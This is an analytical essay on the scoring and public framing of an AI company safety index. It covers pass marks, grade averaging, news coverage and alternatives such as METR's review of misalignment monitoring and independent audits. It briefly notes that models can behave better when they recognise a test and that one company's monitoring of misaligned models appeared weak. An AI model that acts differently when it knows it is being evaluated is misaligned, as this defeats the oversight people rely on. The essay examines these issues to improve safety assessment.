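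If the passing grade were C, three companies could advertise that they had passed an independent safety assessment. Google DeepMind would pass by 0.01 points. Even in a domain graded by all seven reviewers, if one of them graded the company a full letter lower, its overall score would drop by 1/42, or about 0.02, and it would fail. It would also fail, with 1.95, if the overall score averaged the published letter grades instead of the underlying scores. Meta, at 1.32, would need to improve by a total of about four full letter grades across the six domains to pass, and improving by three would not change its result.

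With whole-letter grades, no company could claim sole first place from the grades alone. But Google DeepMind would also look as good as Anthropic, which finished 0.65 points ahead. This would take away Anthropic's reward for its lead and give Google DeepMind less reason to catch up.

A rater could also combine rules by averaging the domains but capping the result at one full letter above a company's weakest domain. Anthropic's lowest grade, a D+, is worth 1.3, so its overall score would drop to 2.3. OpenAI would keep its 2.28, just below the same cap, and Google DeepMind would get a 2.0. Anthropic's lead would shrink from 0.38 points to 0.02, and it could rebuild that lead only by improving its existential safety. Meta would fall from 1.32 to 1.0. The five companies below it already score less than 1.0, so the cap wouldn't affect them, and their scores would still rise with each improvement.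 For an index that treats loss of control as a central danger, this seems a better compromise than using either the plain average or the weakest domain alone, although it is harder to explain in a headline.

### Why a pass mark is a judgment about risk

Let *q*(*g*) be the chance that a company with grade *g* causes a catastrophe, and let *r* be the highest chance that someone is willing to accept. The pass mark for that person is

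the lowest grade *g* for which *q*(*g*) ≤ *r*.

Two people can agree on every fact about a group of AI companies and still disagree about which ones pass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company with a C has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe over the next decade, a company with a B has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and a company with an A has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases might accept 1 in 100 and set the pass mark at C. Someone who thinks no private company may impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it might require an A, or fail every company.

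If nine companies each had an independent 1 in 100 chance, their combined chance would be about 8.6 percent, so a standard that looks tolerable for one company may be much too low for an industry.

Nobody knows the values of *q*. FLI's reviewers decide whether serious harms are "well-controlled" or "mostly controlled," and neither phrase corresponds to a probability. Choosing a pass mark therefore requires a value judgment about *r* and a guess about *q*. The seven reviewers are qualified to estimate *q*, but their expertise doesn't give them special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

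This is a respectable reason for FLI not to name a pass mark. FLI also has a political reason, since announcing that a C is enough would in effect certify three companies. An organization that campaigns against building superintelligence, and whose chair signed the MisAnthropic Statement, would hardly want to do that. But FLI already rules out some grades when it says that a C+ is far from adequate. It could state this as a minimum, for example that no grade below a B would satisfy its reviewers, without promising that a B would.

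### How the framing fared in the news

Of eight outlets that covered the Summer 2026 edition, most kept FLI's warning. Axios led with the retreat from safety pledges and gave Anthropic's rank and C+ together in the third paragraph. WKNO's public radio item, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), also emphasized the retreat. eWeek reported in its headline that the top grade was a C+. So did TIC's en la Web, a small Spanish site, in *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (2026), which added that nobody had really won.

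eNCA and Digital Journal (2026) both ran a story from the news agency AFP under the headline *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. AFP opens with Anthropic's top score but reports in the same sentence that the industry is failing to combat "existential" threats.

Two outlets put more weight on the winner. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions the top grade of C+ in the second half of its headline, but its first paragraph says only that Anthropic "has eclipsed its competitors." The journalist Nihal Krishan emphasized the winner most, in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026).

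| Outlet | Headline | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | All fall short | All fall short |
| WKNO | All fall short | All fall short |
| TIC's en la Web | All fall short | All fall short |
| eNCA | All fall short | Both |
| Digital Journal | All fall short | Both |
| eWeek | All fall short | Both |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Both | Anthropic leads |
| Krishan | Anthropic leads | Anthropic leads |

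In the table, a retreat from safety commitments counts as falling short. Six of the eight headlines are about the industry's failings, and none presents Anthropic's first place as reassuring. Two more headlines are also about the industry's failings and name no leader: La Nación's *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026), in Paraguay, and Estado de Minas' *Indústria global de IA não atende padrões de segurança, alerta relatório* (2026), in Brazil. The Brazilian story is AFP's and the Paraguayan one may be too, so they add little independent evidence.

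Krishan opens by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts." The headline puts "safest" in quotation marks, but the first sentence doesn't, and Anthropic's C+ grade appears in the third paragraph. Calling Anthropic "safest" turns a comparison of nine companies' practices into a claim about safety itself.

Krishan's article contrasts Anthropic's first place with a reported link between its technology and the American missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but that such a use would not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. FLI's Sabina Nong told Krishan that this exposes a flaw in the safeguards. They prohibit certain uses, such as fully autonomous weapons, so even a deadly mistake by Claude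 in helping to choose a target would not violate them.

FLI's reviewers considered the reported link and criticized Anthropic's "questionable military engagements," but still gave it a B- for current harms, the domain that covers military use. No other company scored higher in that domain. A company can therefore rank first even when raters have taken an event this grave into account.

Journalists also introduced mistakes that FLI could not have prevented through design. AFP put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, reversing their places in FLI's table, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East copied the error. AFP also reported that all nine companies were failing on existential threats, but three had received a D or D+. Krishan repeated a mistake by FLI itself, which had wrongly stated that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety.

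The sample is small, and AFP accounts for two of the eight outlets. It may also overstate how well the framing would hold up in another year. Anthropic had come first in all three earlier editions, so its fourth win was much less newsworthy than the retreat from pausing. If OpenAI takes first place next time, editors may well find that more interesting than another disappointing average. Journalists also work from FLI's press release and can interview its staff, while a salesperson who cites the ranking in a meeting has no such reason to pass on the warning.

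### Assessments that don't rank companies

The evaluation group METR examines one company's claim at a time, so no company ranks first. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), it considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

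This separates how dangerous the models probably are from how good the company's evidence is, which a single grade mixes together. Anthropic did reasonably well on the first and badly on the second. Readers can also tell from METR's reason when to stop relying on the conclusion. If the models are safe mostly because they can't yet do enough damage, a more capable model needs a new review.

METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. FLI's reviewers, who work mainly from public documents, could not have discovered this.

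A company could still shorten the result to "independent evaluators agree that our risk is low," which would be true but omit everything that makes the result worrying. Reviewing one company at a time also puts a developer that opens itself to criticism at a disadvantage, because it receives harsh written comments that a secretive rival avoids. A customer choosing between Claude and Grok would learn nothing from METR's review about which company takes more care.

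In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with secure access to confidential information check developers' safety and security claims. They define four AI assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels run from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. FLI's letter grades have no equivalent, so readers can't tell whether a B is based on inspected records or a company's blog posts.

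Brundage and colleagues recognize that audits could falsely reassure people, and they warn against letting auditing become a box-ticking exercise or lag behind the technology. Audit levels would need careful wording, as grades do, because a company that had completed only the most basic audit could advertise that it was "independently audited," and most people would not know that three more demanding levels existed. Numbering the levels helps a little, because "level 1 of 4" shows how basic the audit was, but a company could leave out the number, just as it could leave out a C+ grade.

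A third option is to test the products. In early December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on a tracker that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Its results differed widely between models, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst.

A developer can't improve its result on such a test by publishing a longer policy. The finding is also relevant to Mistral's complaint that FLI penalizes open models, because it suggests that the models' behavior is a problem as well as their developers' paperwork. But a customer who adds safety controls to an open model may end up with a safer system than the one tested, as Mistral argues. Models can also behave better when they recognize a test. A tracker that compares models still ranks one of them first, so its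 results are no harder to advertise than FLI's.

### The cost of warning everyone

The case for public grades depends on customers knowing which company is the most careful, but the more fully news coverage conveys FLI's warning, the less of this information reaches them. In the news sample, someone who read only the headlines would usually learn that the industry was doing badly, but not that Anthropic was doing better than Mistral. If every company expects the same bad headline, none can expect an expensive safeguard to improve its publicity.

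SaferAI can rate every company as weak and still publish percentages that show which is least weak. But if a rater publishes scores detailed enough to reward the leader, anyone can rank the companies and announce the winner. Bands and pass marks hide the order within a group, so they don't reward improvements that leave a company in the same group. Any scoring rule that lets customers identify the most careful developer also lets that developer advertise its rank.

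A rater also cannot control what others quote. FLI published Anthropic's grade as a C+, but Krishan still began with "the safest AI company in the world." Better wording can only make such omissions easier to notice and correct.

FLI could easily improve its current wording. It could replace "stay on top" as the first finding with a sentence like "Anthropic had the highest grade, a C+, and no company is adequate." It could print that sentence in the two-page summary, ask companies to use it whenever they mention their rank, and publicly name any company that shortens it. Customers would still learn who came first, and if a lobbyist left out the rest, anyone who checked the index could see the omission.
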